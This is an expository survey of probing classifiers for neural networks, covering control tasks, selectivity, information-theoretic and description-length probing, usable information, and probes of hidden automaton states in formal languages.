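# Controlling for representational capacity in supervised probes of neural networks

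## What is a probe, and what can its score mean?

A neural network computes its answer in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those activations to predict a labelled property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word or the number of brackets still open at a given point in a string. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, the activations carry information about it. Researchers use probes because a network's answers often reveal little about its intermediate computations.

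Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* traces probing to work from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent words. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied the method to image recognition and called the classifiers "probes". They compared probes to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without changing what they measure. In ResNet-50, an image network with 16 successive blocks, the probes' error fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first to 31% after the last, although the training objective was applied directly only to the final layer.

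In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used the same kind of probe to study how a network computes something over time. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a hidden vector of 15 numbers, to solve nested sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). There are at least two ways to do this. One is to solve each inner bracket separately, which gives −1 after reading the 3. Another is to keep a running total of the whole expression, which gives 6 at the same point. They calculated both sequences of values and trained linear "diagnostic classifiers" to predict each from the hidden vector. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals and at 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values.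 The network was therefore probably doing something close to keeping a running total, though the fit was poor for expressions that branch to the right.

### Training and testing a probe

A probe experiment has five steps.

1. Take a trained network and freeze it, so that nothing in the later steps can change its weights.
2. Run the network on a set of sequences and store the activations of one layer, one vector *h* for each position.
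3. Attach to every vector the true value of the property at that position. This value is the label.
4. Train the probe on part of the sequences to predict the label from the vector.
5. Run the probe on the remaining sequences and count how often it is right.

The network's weights are frozen while the probe trains, because otherwise the network could learn the property during the measurement. The probe is usually either linear or has one hidden layer. A linear probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *Wh* + *b* gives each possible label a weighted sum of the activations *h* plus a constant, and softmax turns these sums into probabilities. A probe with one hidden layer computes softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)), leaving out constant terms, where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer allows the probe to combine activations nonlinearly.

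For example, suppose two units in a layer each hold 0 or 1, and the property is whether they differ. No weighted sum of the two values separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1), so a linear probe fails, while a probe with a hidden layer succeeds. If the network computed the property and stored it across the two units in this way, the linear probe has missed information that the network represents. But if the units merely hold copies of two input symbols, the hidden-layer probe, not the network, has computed the property. Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear model because they wanted it to read out information without performing complex computations of its own. Linear probes also have a practical advantage, since, as Alain and Bengio point out, training one is a convex problem and so cannot get stuck in a false optimum.

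The test set has to consist of whole sequences held out from training. Neighbouring positions in a sequence share nearly all of their history, so a probe trained on positions 39 and 41 may get position 40 right by matching near-duplicates. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), a study of how transformers follow a changing state, uses a typical protocol. It draws 2,048 fresh sequences, splits them into 1,638 for training and 410 for testing, and takes the activations at positions 17 to 100 of each, which gives about 138,000 training vectors and 34,000 test vectors.

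### Strings with a known hidden state

For natural language, the labels usually come from datasets that people have annotated. For formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey exact rules, a short program can instead compute the correct label at every position. Much of the research on what probes can and cannot establish uses formal languages.

The simplest source of labels is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has finitely many states and always starts in the same one. At each step, it reads a symbol *a*ₜ and moves from its current state *q*ₜ to the next state *q*ₜ₊₁ = δ(*q*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where δ is the transition function. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole string.

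Parity is the standard example. Its automaton has two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. A last-bit machine also has two states, but they record only whether the latest symbol was 0 or 1. The table traces both machines on the string 10110 and on 00110, which differs only in its first symbol.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
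|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity | odd | odd | even | odd | odd |
| Last bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| String B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity | even | even | odd | even | even |
| Last bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The changed symbol reverses the parity at every later position. In the last-bit machine, its effect is gone after one step, because every 0 leads to the same state whatever came before. Parity is a permutation automaton, which means that no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Two histories that lead to different parity states therefore stay in different states as long as the same symbols follow both.

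*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies whether agents trained by reward come to represent the state of a hidden automaton. Its family of tasks includes both kinds of automaton. Each automaton reads a binary number from left to right and keeps the remainder after division by *k*. When the bit *b* arrives, the remainder *r* becomes 2*r* + *b*, reduced modulo *k*. For odd *k*, the doubling is reversible, so the result is a permutation automaton. For *k* = 2, only *b* remains after the reduction, so the result is the last-bit machine. Parity and the last-bit machine have the same number of states, so the number of states does not determine how much of the past a network has to remember.

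Dyck languages, the sets of correctly nested bracket strings, require a different kind of memory. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses *k* types of bracket and a maximum nesting depth *m*. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, so it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 along the string ([{}]). Tracking depth is enough when there is only one type of bracket, but several types require a stack, a list of the open brackets from which the most recent is always removed first. The strings ([ and [( have equal depth but require different closing brackets, so a probe for depth and a probe for the top of the stack test for different things. A finite automaton can recognize the language only if depth is limited, because the number of possible stacks is then finite, at 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᵐ. For example, two bracket types and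 a maximum depth of three give 15 stacks.

### From accuracy to recovery

Belinkov asks what one should make of a probe that scores 87.8. The number means little without something to compare it with. The simplest comparison is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most frequent label. The probe gap is the probe's held-out accuracy minus this baseline. Allchin also computes the recovery, which is the gap as a share of the room above the baseline:

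recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

A recovery of 0 is no better than the baseline, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose an automaton has three states, A, B and C, which occur 400, 350 and 250 times in a test set of 1,000 positions. Always predicting A gives a majority baseline of 0.40. A probe that gets 700 positions right has an accuracy of 0.70, a probe gap of 0.30 and a recovery of 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. On a task with two labels, one of which covers 90% of the positions, a probe with a higher accuracy of 0.93 has a gap of only 0.03 and a recovery of 0.03/0.10 = 0.30. Gaps from tasks with different baselines are not directly comparable, because the gap cannot exceed 1 − maj. Recovery divides the gap by this maximum, which puts the tasks on one scale.

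Recovery doesn't show which labels a probe gets wrong. In the three-state example, a probe that always recognises A and answers B for everything else gets 750 positions right and reaches a recovery of 0.58, although it cannot tell B from C at all. Allchin therefore also reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for each label so that frequent labels don't dominate. In this example it is 0.67, the average of 1, 1 and 0.

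### Why a probe may score well

Researchers usually hope the explanation is that the network encodes the concept, meaning that it learned in training to compute the property and store it in its activations. But activations can also encode a property in a trivial sense. A string of bits determines its own parity, so any activations that preserve the whole string also contain its parity. Alain and Bengio make the general point with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that later layers can lose information about the input but never add any. Layers can still change how accessible the information is. A picture of a lion and a printout of its bytes have the same content, but a person can recognize the lion only in the picture. A probe result is interesting when it shows that the network has made a property easy to read.

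A probe may instead score well because it learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe that if activations preserve the input without loss, a powerful probe can learn any task from them, given enough labelled examples. The score then reflects the power of the probe. To address this, they propose the control task, which measures how well the same probe learns random labels.

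A probe may also score well because the answer was available from the input or the architecture before the network learned anything. The last-bit machine is an extreme case, since its state is the current symbol. *Refit the Probe* (2026) provides a less obvious case by training probes to read bracket depth in real Python code. At the input layer, before the networks process anything, the probes are right 85.9% of the time for Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and 81.6% of the time for Mamba-130M, a recurrent design of similar size. Most of the code is only shallowly nested, so the labels are unbalanced. *Refit the Probe* therefore draws no conclusion from the absolute scores. It compares how far into each network the probe comes within one point of its best accuracy, which is 55% of the way through Pythia and 83% of the way through Mamba.

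Position in the sequence can also leak the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when the experimenter patches them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones, so a probe can score well by detecting only a state's position.

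A network's architecture can lower a probe's error even when the weights are random. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% on the raw image to 2% on its layers' random features. Someone who had probed only the trained network might have attributed that improvement to learning.

None of this shows whether the network uses the property that the probe predicts. The probe and the network are trained separately, and Belinkov stresses that a high score establishes a correlation between the activations and the property, not that the network uses the property to make its predictions.

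### Why a probe may score badly

Hupkes and colleagues took low accuracy to suggest that the hidden state does not represent the information. That is a reasonable first guess, but it is sometimes wrong, and even when it is right, it does not explain why the information is missing.

The architecture may be unable to represent the concept. For example, a network that receives only the last eight symbols of a 32-symbol string cannot represent the parity of the whole string, however long it trains.

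A network may also lack a concept that its architecture could represent, because training did not produce it. From the outside, this looks much the same as a limit of the architecture. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven mathematical theories of what transformers can do with the behaviour of trained transformers. Several of the theories predict that parity is hard because transformers cannot express it. Small transformers did fail on parity, but they failed to fit even their own training data. Altabaa and colleagues take this as evidence of an obstacle in optimisation rather than a limit on what the architecture can express. A theory can therefore correctly predict failure for the wrong reason. Similarly, a probe of one trained network is poor evidence about its architecture, because another training method or more training might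 have produced the concept.

The remaining possibility is that the concept is there but the probe or its data missed it. A linear probe misses whatever the network stores in a non-linear form, as in the example of the two units. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* notes that its results concern one linear decoding task and do not rule out other encodings or non-linear decoders. Too little training data has a similar effect, as does data in which some states rarely occur.

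### Whose behaviour supplies the data

When a network only classifies strings, the experimenter decides which strings the probe gets, but an agent's choices help determine what happens next. In Allchin's tasks, each step emits one symbol. With a fixed probability, the agent picks the symbol, and otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent receives a reward at the end if the hidden automaton is in an accepting state.

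An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Sequences produced by the trained agent's own behaviour are on-policy data, and sequences from any other source, usually uniformly random play, are off-policy data. An agent that steers well may keep the automaton in a few favourable states, so that on-policy data contain few examples of the other states. The probe's score then depends on both what the agent represents and which states it tends to visit.

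Off-policy data serve two purposes that are easy to confuse because the sequences and labels can be identical. In a supervised capacity test, the experimenter trains the whole network on random play to predict the true state, to find out whether the architecture can represent the state at all. In an off-policy read-out, the experimenter freezes the agent's network after reward training, runs it on random play and trains only a probe, so the result is about that particular trained network rather than the architecture.

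The results can differ widely. Allchin found that a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network, predicted the state with an accuracy of 1.00 when trained on labels. After a deliberately weak form of reinforcement learning on the parity task, a probe of the same architecture on the agent's own data had a gap of 0.01. The accuracy of 1.00 is not evidence that the agent keeps track of parity, because the network that reached it has the same design as the agent's network but different weights.

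## How much of a probe's score is the probe's own work?

A probe learns from labels, just as the network in a supervised capacity test does, so some of the probe's accuracy may come from its own training rather than from the network it reads. Suppose a probe predicts the part of speech of each word in a sentence. If the activations merely identify the word, the probe can learn from its training data that *cat* is a noun and *the* is a determiner. It will score well even if the network never learned to group words into nouns and determiners. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's paper, compares this to training a classifier on a camera's pictures. The classifier can learn to recognise objects in the pictures, but that doesn't mean the camera learned to recognise them.

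### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang measure this kind of memorisation with a control task. They assign each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and every occurrence of the word carries that tag, whatever the context. In their example, *the* and *ran* both get tag 10, *cat* gets 37 and *dog* gets 15, so "The cat ran" is labelled 10, 37, 10 and "The dog ran" is labelled 10, 15, 10. They draw common tags more often than rare ones so that the label frequencies resemble those of the real task.

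The network cannot have learned these labels, because they have no connection with the language it trained on. Each label depends only on the word, so the probe can learn them by identifying the word from the activations and memorising its label. The probe cannot do this for words missing from its training data, so the best possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest.

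Selectivity compares the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Low selectivity shows that the probe can memorise a label for almost every word. This removes the main reason to credit the network for the probe's score, though it doesn't prove that the probe memorised labels on the real task.

In their other task, the probe predicts the position of each word's parent in a sentence's dependency tree. Every word except the root attaches to a parent, as an adjective attaches to the noun it modifies. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. These rules work for sentences of any length, whereas a fixed random position chosen for a word might not exist in a shorter one.

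### What the control task showed for ELMo

Hewitt and Liang applied both tasks to ELMo, a language model with a layer of context-free word vectors and two recurrent layers above it that add context. They trained probes on the activations of recurrent layer 1 for 39,832 annotated English sentences. The MLP-1 and MLP-2 probes are multilayer perceptrons with one and two hidden layers, each with 1,000 units by default. For dependencies, the simplest probe is bilinear, so it scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors together through a matrix of weights. The table gives accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points. Hewitt and Liang chose the settings of the "tuned" probes by hand for high selectivity.

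| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Selectivity | Dependency accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear, default | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 6.6 |
| MLP-1, default | 97.3 | 4.5 | 92.3 | −0.7 |
| MLP-2, default | 97.3 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 1.9 |
| Linear or bilinear, tuned | 97.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 7.9 |
| MLP-1, tuned | 97.2 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 6.2 |
| MLP-2, tuned | 97.2 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 3.0 |

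For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points and lowers selectivity by more than 21. The default MLP-1 gets 92.8% of the random labels right, against 71.2% for the linear probe, so its advantage on the real task may come entirely from its greater capacity. The results for dependencies are less clear. MLP-1 is 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, which suggests that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure that a bilinear function cannot extract, but MLP-1 is even more accurate on the random task than on the real one.

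Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 was the most effective way to increase selectivity for parts of speech. It reduced MLP-1's accuracy on random labels to 80.6% and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped for parts of speech but badly hurt accuracy on dependencies. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked better for dependencies. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular regulariser for probes at the time. At a rate of 0.4, it slightly lowered the part-of-speech selectivity of both MLPs, but it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. Early stopping made little difference for parts of speech. No method worked over a broad range of settings, so a researcher who wants a selective MLP has to search for settings that produce one.

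The linear probe and the MLP also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as *rental equipment*, but it often labelled singular names ending in *-s*, such as *Operations* in *Cara Operations Co.*, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signals for names and for plurals in the activations into a distinction of its own.

Selectivity can also change which layer of a network looks better. Earlier studies found part of speech easier to read from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2. The linear probe is also more accurate on layer 1 (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which is closer to the input, so a probe can rely more on memorised pairs of words and tags. They describe the same reversal for dependencies as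 consistent across probes, but their figures show it only for MLP-1. The bilinear probe is both more accurate and slightly more selective on layer 1.

The reversal is weaker evidence about grammar than it first appears. Layer 2 has higher selectivity because the linear probe learns random labels less well from it, at 65.2% against 71.2% for layer 1. A layer can therefore have higher selectivity just because words are harder to identify from it, even if it represents grammar no better. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* accordingly treats the question of which layer is better as open again.

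### The data-processing objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the attempt to separate the probe's work from the network's. They define probing as the estimation of mutual information. If *T* is the label and *R* is the representation, meaning the activations, then

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

Here H(*T*) is the entropy of the label, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once *R* is known. A probe assigns a probability *q*(*t* | *r*) to each label. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ *q*(*t* | *r*) over the true labels, cannot be lower than H(*T* | *R*). Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(*T*) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can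 train, however complex. On this view, "the probe learned the task" and "the representation encodes the property" are not rival explanations.

The argument then takes a more damaging turn. The data-processing inequality, by which processing never adds information, can be written for any function *c* as

I(*T*; *R*) ≥ I(*T*; *c*(*R*))

Let *S* be a sentence and BERT(*S*) the vectors that BERT, a transformer language model, computes from it. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives two different sentences exactly the same vectors. This is a mild assumption, since the vectors consist of real numbers and coincidences are vanishingly unlikely. Some function BERT⁻¹ can then recover the sentence from the vectors, and applying the inequality twice gives

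I(*T*; *S*) ≥ I(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ I(*T*; BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*))) = I(*T*; *S*)

The first and last terms are the same quantity, so all the terms are equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. The same is true of any network that preserves its input, whether or not it has learned anything. A perfect probe would measure how fully a sentence determines its grammar, and would reveal nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call the search for syntax in such vectors "nonsensical" under their definition.

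Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. Real words can be ambiguous (*love* is both a noun and a verb), but a control task gives each word a single label, so a lookup table is the best possible solution. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they point out that memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. That is true, but it matters whether the network memorised the words or the probe memorised them from the experimenter's labels. Their reply about the errors on names such as *Operations* is stronger. The MLP was more accurate overall, so a few characteristic mistakes are a poor reason to trust the linear probe more.

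### Control functions and information gain

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, and they propose control functions. A control task changes the labels, while a control function *c* leaves the labels alone and removes information from the representation. Their examples map each contextual vector back to its word and then replace it with a vector that ignores context. This can be a fastText embedding, which is a pretrained word vector, or a one-hot vector, which has a separate position for every word. The information gain is

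G = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = H(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*)

The information that context adds to the word alone can be estimated with two sets of probes, one trained on BERT's vectors and the other on the control vectors. The estimate is the cross-entropy of the control probes minus that of the BERT probes.

English part-of-speech labels have an entropy of 3.61 bits. About 0.39 bits of uncertainty remain when a probe is given fastText vectors, and 0.23 when it is given multilingual BERT vectors. BERT's gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the labels' entropy. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. For labelling the type of dependency between two words, the gain was positive in every language but never exceeded about 12%.

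Several of the estimated gains for parts of speech are negative, including −0.06 bits in Basque, although the data-processing inequality implies that a true gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes had limited training data and were imperfect to different degrees on the two kinds of vector. The results therefore depended on how easily a probe could learn from each representation, which their definition of information excludes. They conclude that probing research needs a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

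### How close are the two controls?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected. They write a probe's cross-entropy as

cross-entropy = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities *q* are from the true ones, *p*. Since H(*T*) is fixed, a low cross-entropy can result from a representation that is rich in information or from a probe that has fitted the task well. These correspond to the two explanations that Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate.

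Zhu and Rudzicz then compare the errors of the two controls, measuring selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Each error is the real probe's divergence minus the control probe's, up to a constant. If the controls are perfectly random, the errors differ only by terms that depend on the randomisation and the label frequencies.

The proof requires random labels that are independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the label depends on the word, which can usually be recovered from the activations. The fastText control is not random either, because it deliberately keeps the word's identity. The proof therefore covers only idealised versions of both methods.

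The experiments give little further support for the claim that selectivity and information gain are equivalent. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by each criterion. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. These correlations are weak, so choosing a probe by one criterion gives little assurance that it does well on the other. Zhu and Rudzicz call the agreement high because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single control, but that correlation is also weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. Belinkov's review describes the two criteria as almost equivalent in theory and in practice, but the evidence does not establish the claim about practice.

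### Paying for the labels in bits

If a sentence and its activations contain the same information, they differ only in how hard that information is to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty by the number of bits Alice needs to send the labels to Bob when both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. If they share a trained probe that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, Alice can send that label in −log₂ *p* bits, which is one bit when *p* is 1/2 and two when *p* is 1/4. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed for him to obtain one.

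The online code includes this cost indirectly. Alice first sends a small block of labels without any prediction. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all *n* labels. With *K* possible labels and blocks that end at positions *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₛ = *n*, the total length is

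L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *s* − 1, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples.

Suppose we send the labels for 800 examples, each with four possible values, in blocks that end at examples 100, 200, 400 and 800. Without any prediction, each label takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or 1,600 bits in all. The table compares an invented stand-in for a real task, which the probe learns quickly, with random labels, which it masters only after 400 examples.

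| Examples | Real task, bits per label | Bits for block | Random labels, bits per label | Bits for block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 201–400 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 300 |
| 401–800 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Total | | 500 | | 800 |

By the last block, both probes predict equally well, so comparing their final performance would show no difference. The code for the random labels is 300 bits longer because the probe needed more examples to learn them.

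Voita and Titov trained an MLP-2 probe on ELMo's context-free word layer. It predicted 93.7% of the real part-of-speech tags correctly and 96.3% of the random labels, so selectivity was negative. The random labels were easier to predict because they depend only on the word, while real tags sometimes depend on context that this layer lacks. The online code was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random labels. Across ten probe settings on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

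They also tested a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Training to minimize the code length removes units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random labels kept 272 and 260. The variational and online codes gave similar results, so needing few examples and needing few units seem to reflect the same regularity in the activations.

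Description length ranks the two contextual layers differently than selectivity suggested. Encoding the real tags takes 96 kilobits with layer 1 and 115 with layer 2, so layer 1 does better by this measure. Encoding the random labels takes 515 and 717 kilobits respectively, which agrees with Hewitt and Liang's finding that they are harder to learn from layer 2. The two studies' measurements are therefore consistent, but the studies differ on whether difficulty in learning random labels should count in a layer's favour.

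The bit count still depends on the researcher's choices. Both codes require choosing a family of probes, and the variational code also requires choosing a prior, an initial assumption about which weights are likely. Changing the prior can change which kind of probe gets a low bit count.

### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) raise that last objection in *Pareto Probing* and propose reporting accuracy and complexity separately. For each representation, they train many probes and keep those that no other probe beats on both simplicity and accuracy. These probes form a Pareto frontier, a curve that shows the highest accuracy reached at each level of complexity.

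Their results show that looking only for simple probes misleads researchers, because one-hot word vectors then appear to encode grammar better than BERT does. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity for linear probes. This happens because the word alone usually determines its part of speech. A lookup table built from the training data got 86% of the English tags right.

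For probes with hidden layers, Pimentel and colleagues measure complexity by how well the probe fits training data with shuffled labels. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffle the labels of individual occurrences, so the same word can have several labels. They summarise each frontier by the area beneath it. For recovering the whole dependency tree of an English sentence, BERT scored 0.57, fastText 0.40 and one-hot vectors 0.32. BERT also scored higher than the other two in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

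They conclude that researchers should probe for harder properties. If the input symbol nearly determines the label, a probe can reveal little about what the network has learned, even with a careful control.

### Usable information

The data-processing inequality is a theorem, so any reply to Pimentel and colleagues has to question whether mutual information is the right quantity to measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the plain text is far more useful to anyone else.

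They therefore restrict the predictions to a chosen family *V* of functions, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(*T* | *R*) = inf over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*[*R*](*T*)

The usable information, or *V*-information, is the reduction in this cost that *R* makes possible:

I_V(*R* → *T*) = H_V(*T*) − H_V(*T* | *R*)

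If *V* contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase it.

In the two-unit example, let each unit hold 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and let the label be whether they differ. The label has an entropy of one bit, and the two units determine it completely, so the mutual information is one bit. A linear probe can do no better than give both labels a probability of 1/2, so its average log loss is still one bit per label, and the information it can use is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Suppose the next layer has a unit that is active only when the two values differ. The mutual information is still one bit, but the information usable by a linear probe has risen from zero to one bit.

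*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea directly to probes. Training a probe to minimise cross-entropy amounts to searching the family *V* for its best member, so the result estimates usable information. The paper's conclusion from the inequality is the opposite of the one in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. It argues that if mutual information does not distinguish a useful representation from an arbitrary numbering of all sentences, probing should measure something else.

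Their method also gives a better comparison of ELMo's layers. They train one linear probe on the context-free word vector alone and another on that vector together with a contextual layer. The difference in score is the usable information the layer adds. Because the probe always has the word vector, a layer isn't penalized for making the word harder to identify. For a coarse set of part-of-speech tags, layer 1 adds 0.22 bits and layer 2 adds 0.20. Simply subtracting the word vector's score from each layer's score gives 0.20 and 0.16, so easier access to the word explains about half of layer 1's lead under subtraction. For dependency types, layer 1 adds 1.00 bits and layer 2 adds 0.87.

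Pimentel and Cotterell, two of the researchers behind the original objection, revised it in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), because mutual information assumes knowledge of the true probabilities, which no probe with finite data has. They model the probe as a learner that updates its beliefs with each example, and measure how much a representation improves its predictions after *N* examples. By this measure, processing can add information, and a representation can even make predictions worse. With very little data, BERT's large vectors led the learner to overfit and predict worse than it would have from the label frequencies alone. As the data grow without limit, the measure approaches usable information, or full mutual information if the probe family contains the true distribution. The original argument therefore holds for ideal probes with unlimited data,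 but it does not make actual probing experiments pointless.

### Should a probe be linear?

The usual advice is to use a linear probe, because it can do little computation of its own. It cannot compute parity from a copy of a bit string, so if it predicts parity almost perfectly from the network's activations, the network must have done at least part of the computation.

A linear probe also needs a control, because it can memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71.2% of the random labels, and it still learned 64.0% after they restricted its weight matrix to rank 10, which makes every prediction depend on just ten weighted sums of the input. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers each, so a linear probe has many weights it can use to fit arbitrary labels.

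A linear probe can also miss information that the network has. Alain and Bengio argued for linear probes because a classifier's final layer is itself linear, so the layers before it have to make the answer linearly readable. This is a good reason to use a linear probe just before the output, but activations in earlier layers feed into components that can combine them nonlinearly.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same form as the component that receives the activations. They tested this on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare words. A head uses two different matrices, so the weight from word A to word B can differ from the weight from B to A. Their attentional probe has the same structure but learns its own matrices from labelled dependency trees. They estimate that an English sentence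 contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The attentional probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, but a version that had to use the same matrix twice, as in some earlier probes, extracted only 23. So a probe that is too simple can underestimate what the network's own components could extract.

A probe with the same architecture as a model component can succeed even if the component itself does not extract the information. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced their trained probes with BERT's original attention heads, none of the heads produced weights that closely resembled a syntax tree.

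Belinkov notes that nonlinear probes often score higher than linear ones but rank representations in the same order. Ranking by selectivity can reverse that order. It makes sense to run a linear probe and a small MLP on the same activations, each with its own control. If both succeed, the property is easy to read from the activations. If only the MLP succeeds and its control accuracy is low, the network probably stores the property in a nonlinear form. If its control accuracy is high, the MLP may have learned the task itself.

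### Where random labels are the wrong control

Control tasks suit properties of individual words, but Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. The difficulty is greater for formal languages. A binary string has only two "word types", 0 and 1, so a control task that gives each type a random label requires the probe to memorise at most two labels. Almost any probe can do that if the activations reveal the current symbol, however well it can memorise longer histories. Probes for hidden states need other controls, such as shuffling whole sequences of labels.

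Some probes are not trained on labelled examples from the test task. For example, to look for signs that a model recognises when it is being evaluated, researchers average its activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then measure how well the resulting direction in activation space separates the two classes in a different dataset. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, argues that control tasks do "not transfer unchanged" to this method. The method trains no classifier that could memorise the test labels, so shuffling them does not measure the main source of freedom, the experimenter's choice of prompts.

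Noël built 36 directions for each model by pairing each of six wordings of the evaluation prompt with each of six wordings of the ordinary prompt, keeping the task text identical. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, changing only the ordinary wording moved the correlation between model size and score from +0.94 to −0.82. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, was 0.9995 for two directions built from the same wording but different tasks, and only 0.37 for different wordings.

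Noël keeps the random-label control and adds a second one that randomises the direction itself. Surface features of the text largely separate the two classes in the test set, and a direction with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial fraction of each published score.

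## Did training put the concept there, or was it readable already?

A control task measures how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, but it cannot show whether training made the real labels easier to predict. A highly selective probe may score just as well on an untrained network, because random weights mix a layer's input without erasing it. If the layer is wide enough, different inputs usually produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

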